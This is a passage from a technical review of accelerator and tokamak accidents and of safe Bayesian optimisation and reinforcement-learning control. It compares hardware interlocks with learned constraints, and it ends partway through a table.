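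CERN connected the magnet's fault signal directly to the beam interlock and delayed the current cut by about 10 milliseconds, so the interlock acts first. It moved the current check to 2 milliseconds before extraction. It also adopted a monitor that can react to a 0.1% change in this magnet's current within 0.1 milliseconds. The same type of monitor now protects the LHC against a D1 trip.

Wenninger and Goddard also blame the way the test was organised. CERN had combined commissioning and high-intensity tests in a continuous 72-hour period, nobody had sole responsibility for safety, and delays had put the team under pressure. The team kept using intense beam while it was still investigating the trips.

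### A release beyond the assumed worst case

The LHC accident of 19 September 2008 happened while CERN was testing the main magnet circuit in one sector without beam. A defective connection between two magnets opened, and an electric arc formed. CERN's *Summary of the analysis of the 19 September 2008 incident* places the fault between a dipole and a quadrupole. *Hadron Colliders* (2026) puts the magnetic energy released at about 600 MJ.

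The arc let helium escape from the magnets, and the resulting pressure wave damaged about 600 m of the machine. Schmidt reports that 53 magnets needed repair and that debris polluted the beam pipes over more than 2 km. The LHC was out of operation for a year. When it returned, CERN kept the beam energy at or below 4 TeV until 2013 because of the accident.

The pressure relief was too small because the designers had based their safety analysis on the largest helium release they considered credible, and Sakharov reports that the actual flow was substantially greater. Several tonnes of helium entered the tunnel. According to CERN (2018), engineers revised the worst case and planned new relief devices that would increase the discharge area eightfold on some magnet enclosures. They also laid about 160 km of signal cables.

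CERN states that the safety procedures were in force and that nobody was at risk. Keeping people away from the magnets during a test protects them no matter how much helium escapes, but a relief valve works only up to the flow its designers assumed. Any hard limit that engineers derive from a worst case has the same weakness. A tuner cannot override the limit, but it may find a combination of settings that the worst-case analysis left out.

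### Software in place of hardware interlocks

The Therac-25 was a medical accelerator, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, that treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died from their injuries. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner (1993).

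The Therac-25 made X-rays by firing a very intense electron beam at a metal target. For electron treatment, it used a much weaker beam and no target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The greatest danger was that the machine would fire the intense beam with no target in the way, and it relied largely on software to prevent this.

In two accidents in Texas in 1986, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software registered only part of the correction, so it moved the turntable to the electron position but left the beam at X-ray intensity. One patient received an estimated 165 to 250 grays in a small area, compared with about 2 grays in a normal treatment. The dose detectors saturated, so the display showed an underdose. The machine paused with an obscure error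 code, and the operator pressed one key to continue, as staff often did after harmless faults.

A different error caused an overdose in Washington State in 1987. The software checked the turntable's position only when a one-byte variable was not zero. It added one to the variable on each pass through a loop, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could fire with the turntable in the wrong place.

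The earlier Therac-20 had the same editing error, but it also had independent hardware interlocks. When users triggered the error, a fuse blew or a breaker opened, and nobody was overdosed. The manufacturer reused parts of the software in the Therac-25 and left out many of the hardware interlocks. The Therac-20's good record reflected its hardware protection, so it gave little reason to trust the software alone. A laboratory whose AI tuner has never caused an accident may likewise owe that record to an interlock, and removing the interlock could allow an accident.

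A 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. After the accidents, the manufacturer added a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam after a single bad pulse and an independent sensor for the turntable's position. It also removed operators' ability to resume treatment by pressing one key after a dose error.

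### Damage from small or unnoticed losses

Small beam losses can also damage an accelerator. The Spallation Neutron Source in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is a linear accelerator that sends protons to a target to produce neutrons. Some of its superconducting cavities deteriorated after brief losses of only about 100 joules, less than a ten-thousandth of the energy in the 2004 accident at CERN. In one of Schmidt's examples, the loss lasted 16 microseconds. A beam of that duration carried 30 joules at the end of the first accelerating section, 66 at the end of the next and 350 at the end of the superconducting section.

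The mechanism is not fully understood, but engineers assume that stray beam releases gas or particles from the cavity's surface, which makes electrical arcs more likely. After some of these losses, operators had to run a cavity at a lower field. Warming and reconditioning the cavity usually helped, but in one case the laboratory had to replace a whole module. Staff have since tried to predict such losses.

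A threshold on each loss does not limit how many small losses a component receives over months. The longest time window of the LHC's loss monitors, for instance, is 84 seconds. A tuner that causes frequent small losses could stay within every threshold and still wear out a cavity. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to keep a running total of losses for each component and set a limit on that total.

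Some damage goes unnoticed until staff open the machine. At HERA, they found grooves in a tungsten collimator, although nobody had noticed any impact during operation. In *Origin of the Damage to the Internal High Energy Beam Dump*, Kain, Cornelis and colleagues describe a similar discovery at the Super Proton Synchrotron, where an inspection during a shutdown revealed significant damage to the aluminium part of a beam-absorbing block. A dump can therefore look successful in the operating records while the absorber is deteriorating.

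### Sudden beam losses at SuperKEKB

Protection at SuperKEKB, an electron–positron collider in Tsukuba, Japan, is still too slow to contain sudden beam losses. Much of the beam can disappear within a few turns of 10 microseconds each, while the beam dump takes 20 to 30 microseconds after detection. *Anomaly Detection in Bunch Oscillations for Early Warning of Sudden Beam Loss* (Haigh, Horak et al., 2026) reports that these losses have damaged collimators and about 2% of the control lines in the innermost detector of the Belle II experiment. Belle II has since taken data with that detector switched off.

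Dust is the main suspected cause of the sudden beam losses. Staff reproduced the losses by knocking on the beam pipe, and they found black stains at joints where a vacuum sealant had degraded. *FCC-ee Lessons from SuperKEKB* (2025) notes that many losses occurred near these joints, together with bursts of gas pressure. In 2024 there were more than five sudden losses a day at the highest currents. The laboratory removed sealant from joints throughout the positron ring before the 2025 and 2026 runs, and the rate fell. But there were still 102 losses in 155 operating days, or about two every three days, and 37 of them quenched the magnets that focus the beams for collision.

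Haigh and colleagues looked for an earlier warning in recordings of the beam's position from 208 losses in 2024. They trained a neural network to forecast the normal motion of the bunches and treated large departures from the forecast as a warning. On 173 losses not used for training or calibration, the best-balanced version responded before a detector based on lost charge in 86–90% of cases. It gained 25 to 30 microseconds on average, about as long as the dump takes.

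This conflicts with *Beam-dust interactions in an e+e- collider* (2025), which says that the losses begin without any such oscillation. The recordings are good evidence that many losses do follow one. However, every recording ends in a real loss, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the network would trip falsely in normal running. The charge detector was also only a stand-in for the sensors that now trigger the dump. Haigh and colleagues recommend first running the network alongside the existing system, without letting it dump the beam.

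If the network later gains that authority, it will be a learned part of an interlock. As long as the existing sensors can still trigger a dump on their own, the network's mistakes could cause false trips but could not prevent a necessary one. Designers of a new machine can also avoid this source of dust. The proposed FCC-ee, a much larger electron–positron collider, will use neither the sealant nor this type of joint.

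### The accidents compared

| Accident | Failed link | What stopped it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Software errors, with no hardware interlock to catch them; operators resumed after errors | The machine paused, but only after the overdose | Hardware shutdown circuit, independent position sensor, no one-key restart after dose errors |
| Tevatron, 2003 | Loss monitors masked; quench sampling too slow | Nothing in time; the collimators took the beam | Faster quench detection, hard stops, new loss monitors |
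| SPS transfer line, 2004 | False sensor signals; wrong interlock logic; current check too early | Nothing; the beam hit the chamber in one pass | Extraction blocked before the current is cut, later check, faster current monitor |
| LHC, 2008 | Defective connection; release larger than the assumed worst case | Nothing contained the helium | Revised worst case, larger relief devices |
| LHC orbit feedback, 2011 | Stuck position monitor | Not stated; the beam was lost | Not stated; Schmidt suggests checking the steering magnets |
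| J-PARC, 2013 | Faulty power supply; warning without a stop; slow shutdown; leaky containment; restart after an alarm, according to the press | Nothing; the pulse was over in 5 ms | Lower current limit, faster shutdown, airtight target chamber, alert status |
| Spallation Neutron Source cavities | Small losses still caused damage | The losses were brief | Lower fields, reconditioning, one module replaced |
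| HERA collimator | No sign of the damage during operation | Not known | Not stated |
| SuperKEKB, continuing | Dump slower than the loss; cause not fully understood | The dump, often too late to prevent damage | Sealant removed; earlier detection under study |

Most of these accidents are on record because they injured people, broke equipment or stopped a machine for days or months. Schmidt observed in 2016 that presentations of what had gone wrong during accelerator operation were uncommon. Near misses and successful dumps get less attention, though the LHC is a partial exception. CERN's *Premature Dumps 2011* counts 482 dumps, of which 375 were not programmed. *Machine Protection System response in 2011* (Zerlauth, Schmidt and Wenninger, 2012) reviews the events of that year that had put equipment at risk.

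A list of accidents therefore cannot show how often protection fails, because that also requires the number of demands. Even a complete count of successes would leave much uncertainty. Suppose that all 375 unprogrammed dumps in 2011 had been real demands and that the protection had worked every time. A common rule puts the upper limit on the failure probability, with 95% confidence, at 3 divided by the number of trials:

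3 ÷ 375 = 0.008, or one failure in 125 demands.

The strictest level in IEC 61508 requires fewer than one in 10,000.

None of these accidents involved a learning algorithm controlling the machine. That is weak evidence about the safety of AI tuners unless laboratories also publish how long the tuners have run and how often an interlock had to stop them.

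## Safe Bayesian optimisation and limits estimated from data

Evidence on how well learned constraints work comes from mathematical proofs, simulations and a few tests on real equipment. Much of it concerns safe Bayesian optimisation, a variant of the tuning method that Gu and colleagues used at Brookhaven. The algorithm models the objective and each quantity that has a limit, and tries only settings that it predicts will stay within every limit.

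### Predictions with an uncertainty

The model is usually a Gaussian process. It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that states how closely the values at two settings should be related. The relation is strong for neighbouring settings and fades with distance, and a number called the length scale determines how fast. After some measurements, the model gives every untested setting x a predicted value μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is one standard deviation:

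μ(x) = kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k

Here y lists the measured values, the vector k holds the kernel values between x and each tested setting, the matrix K holds those between pairs of tested settings, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the variance of the measurement noise. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements, and nearby ones generally count most. The uncertainty is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them. The second formula does not include the measured values, so if the kernel and noise level are fixed, a surprising measurement does not increase the uncertainty.

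A setting counts as safe if

μ(x) + βσ(x) ≤ limit

for every constraint, where β determines how cautious the search is. Suppose the limit on a loss signal is 10 and β = 2. If the model predicts 6 with σ = 1.5, the upper bound is 6 + 2 × 1.5 = 9, and the algorithm may try the setting. If the prediction is still 6 but σ = 2.5, the bound is 11 and the algorithm must leave the setting alone. The refused setting may be harmless. A measurement nearby could bring σ down to 2 or less, and the algorithm could then try it.

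### How the safe region grows

The search needs at least one setting that operators already know is safe, such as the machine's current one. Measurements there reduce the uncertainty about nearby settings, so some of them pass the test. Measurements at those settings then extend the region further.

The size of each extension depends heavily on the assumed length scale. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) rescaled every signal so that 0 is its limit and −1 means no signal. Their model predicts 0 wherever it has no data, so untested settings count as unsafe by default. They used β = 1, a safety margin of 10% and a length scale of 0.2, measured as a fraction of each setting's allowed range. With these values, if the first reading is at 20% of the limit and the noise is negligible, the safe region extends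 about 10% of the range in each direction. With the same reading, it would extend about 5% if β were 2, or 25% if β stayed at 1 and the length scale were 0.5.

The algorithm must also decide where in the safe region to measure next. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015 and most later work builds on, chooses from two groups of settings: those that might be the best, and those whose measurement might show that further settings are safe. It measures the setting with the largest uncertainty in either group. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that, under its assumptions, this kind of search eventually explores everything it can reach safely. This search cannot cross an unsafe gap, so it will not find a better setting on the other side.

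### Tests at the Paul Scherrer Institute

Kirschner and colleagues tested the method on two accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. One, the High Intensity Proton Accelerator, delivers a beam of about 1.3 megawatts. There they tried to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 loss signals by adjusting quadrupole magnets early in the machine. The constraints came from 224 signals that can each trigger an interlock, mostly from loss monitors and current and temperature sensors in the collimators. Where a signal had a warning level below its trip level, the group used the warning level, so the learned limit was stricter than the hard one.

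Building the safe region in 16 dimensions at once would take too much computation, so the algorithm alternates between two simpler searches. It makes two trials per magnet close to the best setting found so far to estimate the most promising direction, then ten trials along a line in that direction. In the preferred version, no trial may be more than 10% of the allowed range from the current best setting, because the accelerator's feedback systems need time to adjust after a large change. Without this limit, the low-intensity optimisation took about 1.5 times as long.

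The group compared the method with unconstrained Bayesian optimisation and with two common optimisers that do not account for the limits. Nelder–Mead moves a small cluster of trial points towards better values, and CMA-ES draws random trial points from a distribution that it keeps reshaping.

| Method | Five magnets, low intensity | 16 magnets, full intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Nelder–Mead | Exceeded a limit at steps 2–4; interlock at step 12 | Not reported |
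| CMA-ES | Exceeded a limit at step 12 without an interlock | Interlock; run ended after 50 steps |
| Bayesian optimisation without constraints | Interlock at step 19 | Not reported |
| Safe Bayesian optimisation | No interlock | One version finished two runs; another caused an interlock and ended after 110 steps |

At low intensity, the group first deliberately detuned the magnets. CMA-ES and all the safe versions then reached about the same low loss. At full intensity, the magnets started close to their best settings, so there was less to gain. Overall, the preferred version matched or beat both CMA-ES and human operators on loss.

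The machine protection system was active in both experiments and stopped the beam four times. One stop interrupted a safe version, in one of only three safe runs at full intensity. Kirschner and colleagues suggest two explanations for this stop. They had merged the 224 signals in this experiment into a single constraint by taking the largest at each setting, and the result can have sharp bends that a smooth model fits badly. They had also used no safety margin, so noise on a signal near its limit could have caused the stop.

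The paper's abstract describes tuning "up to 16 parameters subject to 224 constraints", but the 16-magnet runs used the merged constraint. Only the five-magnet experiment modelled the signals separately. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method handles 16 settings and 224 separate constraints together.

The interlock also removed the most informative data. It stopped the beam before the control system recorded the measurement, so nobody knows how far the signals exceeded their limits. An optimiser that discarded such an interrupted trial could propose the same setting again. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reviews ways to learn from these trials. The simplest enters a fixed penalty in place of the missing value. Others insert a pessimistic artificial measurement or train a second model to predict which settings will end a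 trial.

The other accelerator was SwissFEL, which produces X-ray pulses. The optimiser adjusted the path of the electron beam to raise the pulse energy, with readings from 16 loss monitors combined into one constraint. The number of settings is ten in the text but 24 in a figure caption. All three algorithms reached similar pulse energies, but the version with limited steps kept the energy steadier during tuning, which matters if experiments are using the X-rays. The group saw no losses, so the runs did not really test the constraint. An earlier paper from the same group, *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019), reports that the safe version stayed within its constraint at SwissFEL, but technical problems had prevented the use of a monitoring system.

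### Timing lasers at the European XFEL

The European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, has a related problem with less at stake. Its experiments need laser pulses and X-ray pulses to arrive within femtoseconds of each other. A chain of lasers and optical fibres distributes the timing signal over 3.4 km, and each of the five devices in the chain has a feedback controller with two adjustable gains. Poorly chosen gains can make the chain unstable. In *A Safe Bayesian Optimization Algorithm for Tuning the Optical Synchronization System* (2023), Lübsen, Schütte and colleagues tuned all ten gains to minimise the timing error, while requiring that the error never exceed a threshold.

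The algorithm separates exploration from optimisation. It first measures along the edge of the safe region, using cautious assumptions, until the uncertainty there is small. It then freezes the region, refits the length scales to the data and searches inside for the best gains. In a simulation with ten starting points, it found the optimum after 296 trials, compared with 671 for a version of SafeOpt that also searched along lines. In a laboratory chain of one laser and one fibre link, it took about 80 seconds. Nelder–Mead took about 400 seconds to reach equally good results because it needed longer averaging to cope with the noise.

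Lübsen and colleagues do not report a run on the facility itself. Their safety proof assumes that the upper bound lies above the true function everywhere. They acknowledge that ensuring this requires knowledge people usually lack, such as how steeply the function can change.

Roussel and colleagues judged in 2024 that Bayesian optimisation was mature enough for regular accelerator operation. It is less clear whether accelerators regularly use the safe version. The work in Switzerland and Hamburg consisted of dedicated tests, and the hardware examples of safe methods in the 2026 review are mainly drones, drive systems, walking robots and cars.

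### What the guarantee requires

SafeOpt guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 99%, that no trial in the whole search will exceed a limit. Choosing β = 2 does not provide this guarantee. Even if the model is exactly right, a setting whose upper bound equals the limit has a 2.3% chance of exceeding it, so about two violations are expected in 100 such trials. With β = 1, the value used at the Paul Scherrer Institute, the chance is 16% per trial, although the safety margin reduces it.

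For the guarantee to hold, the bounds must be right at every setting and every step simultaneously. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a value of β that achieves this:

β = B + (R/√λ) × √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure, R bounds the strength of the noise, and the determinant grows as measurements accumulate. B is an upper bound on the function's norm, which measures how large and uneven the function is. If k(x, x) = 1, a single bump of height 10 with the kernel's shape has a norm of 10, and a function with more or sharper features generally has a higher norm.

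The guarantee therefore depends on the kernel, the noise bound and B, all of which the user must choose before the first trial. If B is 10, β is at least 10. In the example with a limit of 10 and a prediction of 6, the algorithm could then try the setting only if σ were 0.4 or less, whereas β = 2 allows a σ of up to 2.

Fiedler and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the formula with a convenient constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. They tested the effect on 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10, running each algorithm 10,000 times per function for 20 steps. Some runs stopped at the start because the algorithm could not identify any further setting as safe.

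| Version | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| Slope-based version | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

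The 2,862 violations in 10,000 runs that the paper emphasises came from the worst of the 100 functions. The average was about 4%. The worst case still matters because a laboratory cannot tell beforehand whether its machine resembles the worst function or a typical one. The correct formula removed the violations, but nearly a third of the runs could not start with the correct B, and more than two-thirds could not start with twice that value. This gives users a strong practical reason to choose a constant instead.

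An incorrect length scale can cause violations even if B is correct. When Fiedler and colleagues assumed a length scale four times too long, they counted violations in 12.57% of all runs. They also report 943 violations in 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function, which cannot be right because the worst function's violation rate must be at least as high as the average. Both figures are far above the 1% that the guarantee allowed.

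Their main objection is that nobody knows how to choose B in practice. Mathematicians can describe the norm in several ways, but engineers can't use any of them to turn what they know about a machine into a number. Trials could reveal a suitable value, but they would have to be safe too.

### A repair and the replies

Fiedler and colleagues propose to base safety on two quantities that engineers can interpret: the steepest slope L that the function can have and the largest possible measurement error E. If a measurement at x gave y, then a setting x′ at distance d is safe if

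y + E + L × d ≤ limit.

If a reading y at setting x has an error of at most E, the true value there is at most y + E. If the slope is at most L, the value can rise by at most L × d over a distance d. For example, with a limit of 10, a reading of 6, an error of at most 0.5 and a slope of at most 7 per unit, every setting within half a unit is safe. This guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic if L and E are correct. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try, but a mistake in it can no longer cause a violation.

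If L is too low, the guarantee fails. With a true slope of 14 instead of 7, the signal half a unit away could reach 13.5. In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the test functions themselves and added 10%, which is impossible on a real machine. The zeros in the last row of the table therefore confirm the proof but don't show how well engineers can estimate a slope. The new method also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search will eventually find the best reachable setting, although it performed well in the tests.

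Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that a slope bound is about as hard to obtain as B. They estimate B from the data during the search, an approach that *PACSBO* (2024) introduced. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates their norms, and takes a value near the largest as its estimate. With more measurements, the random functions become more alike and the estimate tightens. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for two. The algorithm also tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials without a violation.

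Their guarantee is weaker than it may appear. With the parameters they used, the probability of safety is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and that bound holds with 99% confidence. The guarantee also assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that the real function comes from, so the random functions amount to a prior belief about the machine.

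Later work still needs such assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) also argues that most algorithms fix β, which deprives their guarantees of practical value. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety at every step, under stated assumptions and from a known safe start. The 2026 review accepts that constants such as 2 or 3 often invalidate the theory, but says they can still produce usefully cautious behaviour. The results at the Paul Scherrer Institute are consistent with this.

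*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) offers a guarantee that needs no assumption about the shape of the constraint function, but the user must accept some violations, at a chosen rate above zero. A laboratory could reasonably accept this if each violation trips the beam and loses half an hour, but not if each one damages a magnet.

### Drift, hysteresis and cliffs

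All but the last of these proofs treat each constraint as a fixed function of the settings. But accelerators drift, and standard SafeOpt handles this badly because it keeps the tightest bounds it has calculated and never removes a setting from the safe region. A setting that was safe in the morning therefore stays permitted in the afternoon, even if new measurements at nearby settings suggest it is no longer safe.

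One remedy is to include time in the kernel, so that old measurements count for less. Suppose the limit is 10, and without data the model predicts 10 with a standard deviation σ of 5. A setting then gives a reading of 6, with negligible noise. When the correlation between that reading and the present value has fallen to 0.95, the prediction is 6.2 and σ is 1.56, so with β = 2 the upper bound is 9.3 and the setting still counts as safe. At a correlation of 0.9, the bound is 10.8 and the setting no longer counts as safe. This can also happen to the machine's current setting, so the algorithm needs to measure it again in time or have somewhere safe to return to.

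In *Online Accelerator Tuning with Adaptive Bayesian Optimization*, Kuklev, Borland and colleagues modelled drift at the Advanced Photon Source and found that this improved tuning in several simulated and experimental cases. Other methods discard old data when the machine seems to have changed, or keep only the most recent measurements. Each needs an assumption about how fast the machine can drift, which a sudden change can invalidate.

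Hysteresis means that a magnet's field depends on its earlier currents as well as its present one. If the optimiser raises a current and then returns it to the old value, the field may not return exactly, and the losses may differ. A model that receives only the present currents has to treat the difference as noise, but the error is systematic, so repeating the measurement does not average it out. Small steps may reduce the effect without removing it. Operators can also take the magnets through a standard cycle before each measurement, but this takes time.

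A cliff is a place where a small change in a setting causes a large change in the result. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a feedback loop that multiplies an error by a factor a at every step. With a = 0.9999 the error slowly disappears, and with a = 1.0001 it grows without limit. After 100,000 steps, the error has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 in the first case and grown by about the same factor in the second. Measurements on the stable side may give little warning of the cliff.

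A smooth model can also miss a narrow peak between two tested settings. With the length scale and β from the Swiss experiments, if two settings 10% of the range apart both give readings at half the limit, the model's upper bound halfway between them is only about 58% of the limit. The real signal could be far higher if the beam clips the edge of a collimator in that gap. Kirschner and colleagues therefore advise choosing ranges in which a change of less than 10% has only a moderate effect. They had accelerator experts choose the ranges and displayed the predicted safe region during the search so that operators could spot an implausible one.

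### What prediction adds to an interlock

Despite these weaknesses, a learned constraint, unlike an interlock, can avoid a bad setting before any beam is lost, which protects uptime. The safe algorithm in Switzerland needed about 1.5 seconds of calculation per step to check 224 constraints, so avoiding a single half-hour interruption would save more time than a thousand steps of calculation take.

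A learned constraint can also handle limits that depend on many settings together. The interlocks at the Paul Scherrer Institute compare each signal with its own threshold, but they don't predict which combinations of magnet currents will push a signal over its threshold. The Gaussian process estimates those combinations from a few dozen trials.

The learned constraints and the interlocks were not fully independent in those experiments, because both used the same signals, and a failed loss monitor could have given both a false reading. A learned constraint also limits only the settings that the optimiser chooses, so it cannot protect against a power supply failure.

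The accuracy a learned constraint needs therefore depends on what happens when it is wrong. If an interlock will stop the beam in time, even the 4% average error rate in Fiedler's tests with β = 2 would cause only occasional interruptions, which a laboratory might prefer to a more cautious search that often cannot start. The same error rate would be unacceptable for the strength of a kicker magnet, which needs a fixed check before the beam moves.

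## Reinforcement learning with penalties, shields and backup controllers

Safe Bayesian optimisation estimates its limits on the real machine, whereas engineers usually train a reinforcement-learning policy in a simulator and then run it with its parameters fixed. The policy can choose an action in a fraction of a millisecond, fast enough to control a fusion plasma. However, the policies described below give no warning when the machine enters a state that training did not cover, so any limits they learned are only as reliable as the simulator. Engineers can add protection that depends less on the policy, up to a backup controller that takes over from it.

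### Training before tuning

*Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues, 2023) compared a trained policy with Bayesian optimisation at ARES, a small electron accelerator in Hamburg. The task was to adjust five magnets until the beam had a requested position and size on a screen. The policy, a small neural network, had trained for six million simulated steps. The simulator randomly varied the incoming beam and the alignment of the magnets so the policy would tolerate differences between the simulator and the machine. Bayesian optimisation started every trial with no earlier data and took five random measurements to build its first model.

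In 300 simulated trials, the policy ended closer to the target 96% of the time. On the real accelerator, it did so in 13 of 22 trials. Chance would produce a result at least that good about a quarter of the time, so the count is weak evidence, although the policy also converged faster. Its final error rose from a median of 4 micrometres in simulation to about 24 on the accelerator, close to the screen's resolution of 20. Several earlier policies had done well in simulation but failed altogether on the accelerator.

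The two methods also failed in different ways. When the beam missed the screen, the camera gave false readings. The policy usually brought the beam back within a few steps, while Bayesian optimisation took many arbitrary steps. In simulation, the policy also adapted when the incoming beam suddenly changed, which made the Bayesian model's earlier measurements misleading. It also compensated for a magnet that failed midway, though this could hide a fault from operators. In rare cases, the policy made the magnets oscillate, and nobody found out why.

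Both methods could move a magnet by at most a tenth of its range per step. The largest bunches carried about 5 millijoules (30 picocoulombs at 154 MeV). A bad setting could therefore do little harm, so the experiment was a good test of tuning but not of protection.

### Why a tokamak is hard to stop

Fusion devices are a harder test. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that holds a hot plasma, a gas of charged particles, in a magnetic field. External coils produce part of the field, and an electric current in the plasma produces the rest. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) simulated a plasma on the scale of ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. The targets for the plasma's thermal energy ranged from 150 to about 450 MJ, which includes the 362 MJ of an LHC beam at its design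 intensity.

A tokamak has no equivalent of the LHC's beam dump. If control fails, the plasma may disrupt, which means it suddenly loses its heat to the wall and its current collapses, putting strong forces on the vessel. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Seo, Kim and colleagues warn that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the parts of ITER that face the plasma.

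Plasmas with a tall cross-section hold heat better but are vertically unstable, so a small displacement grows exponentially unless the coils correct it. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 recent discharges on that Chinese machine disrupted. Vertical displacement caused 77% of those disruptions.

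A tokamak is in a safe state when there is no plasma current in the vessel. The gentle way to reach that state is a ramp-down, which lowers the current and heating while the coils keep the plasma in place. The control system has to keep working until the plasma is gone, so an interlock cannot make the tokamak safe just by switching off the controller or the coils.

### Penalties in the reward

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

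E[Σ γᵏrₖ],

where rₖ is the reward at step k, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. Suppose each violation carries a penalty P, and an aggressive action earns G in extra reward but causes a violation with probability p. Training will favour the action whenever

G > pP.

If G = 2 and P = 100, a 1% chance of a violation carries an expected penalty of only 1, so the policy learns to take the risk. A penalty of 1,000 would reverse this choice but could make the policy too cautious to be useful. Also, p is the probability of a violation in the simulator, which may differ from the probability on the machine.

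The factor γ also weakens penalties for delayed harm. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) used γ = 0.9 and steps of 1 millisecond in training, so harm that occurs 50 milliseconds after an action has a weight of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Such a small weight may be acceptable for a fast instability that the policy can keep correcting, but the penalty would barely discourage an action that slowly overheats a component.

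The best-known use of penalties in fusion is on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a single network to set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. When the simulated plasma crossed an operating limit, such as one on coil current, the simulation stopped and the network received a large negative reward. The group used the same method to keep the network away from conditions that the simulator modelled badly and from coil currents near zero, where the real power supplies sometimes stuck.

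The policy worked on TCV without further training. In the first test, the root-mean-square error in the plasma's boundary was 0.75 cm, better than the 2 cm the group had aimed for. But Degrave and colleagues do not guarantee that such controllers will avoid disruptions. They say that a tokamak that cannot tolerate certain disruptions needs a protective layer, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

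A penalty also covers only what its designers measure. At DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, Subbotin and colleagues rewarded their policy for matching a target shape, with no separate term for the distance to the wall. In a test with more heating than the reference discharge, the plasma's centre stayed on target, but its outer boundary moved significantly closer to the wall. The extra pressure had expanded the plasma, and the policy had set the total coil current 15% lower. Later versions were trained on a wider range of pressures and kept the overall shape error within 1.5 cm.

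On EXL-50U, the reward at each step was the reduction in the plasma's distance from the midplane:

rₖ = |zₖ₋₁| − |zₖ|.

A simulation ended if the distance reached 5 cm. If γ is close to 1, the rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final one. Reaching the limit therefore gives only slightly less total reward than stopping just short of it, even though on the real machine that difference could lead to a disruption.

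### A limit the policy had not trained with

Tearing instability, in which the plasma's nested magnetic surfaces break and reconnect, is a leading cause of disruptions. At DIII-D, Seo and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the likelihood T, between 0 and 1, of such an instability 25 milliseconds ahead. They then trained policies to adjust the heating beams' total power and the plasma's shape, with the reward

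R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise,

where β is a measure of plasma pressure and k is a chosen threshold. If k = 0.5 and β = 2, the reward is 2 when T is 0.49 but −0.1 when T is 0.6. The policy thus learns to raise the pressure only while the predicted risk stays below k. This is a learned constraint on a quantity that is itself a learned prediction.

DIII-D's control system also had a fixed minimum beam power, meant to keep the plasma from dropping out of its high-confinement state, but training had not included it. With k = 0.5 and k = 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end of the main phase. The policy with k = 0.2 was the most cautious and often reduced the power to the minimum. At 5.5 seconds a large instability developed. The prediction network could forecast it 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy commanded a further reduction in power, but the minimum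 prevented this and the plasma disrupted.

The fixed limit, designed to prevent one problem, had blocked the response to another. Seo and colleagues conclude that a moderate threshold works best, which is plausible, but they compared only one discharge at each threshold. The disruption is clearer evidence that designers should train a policy with the command limits the machine will apply.

In Choi and colleagues' ITER-scale simulation, the software clips each command to a permitted range and a maximum step, and the policy receives the clipped setting as an input. The policy can then learn to use another control when heating reaches its maximum. This does not help with a false sensor reading. When the group added an offset to the energy measurement, the policy changed the plasma to bring the false reading back towards its target, which moved the true energy away from the target. The LHC's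 orbit feedback would respond in the same way to a monitor with an offset.

| Controller | Limits used in training | Limits and controls outside the policy |
|---|---|---|
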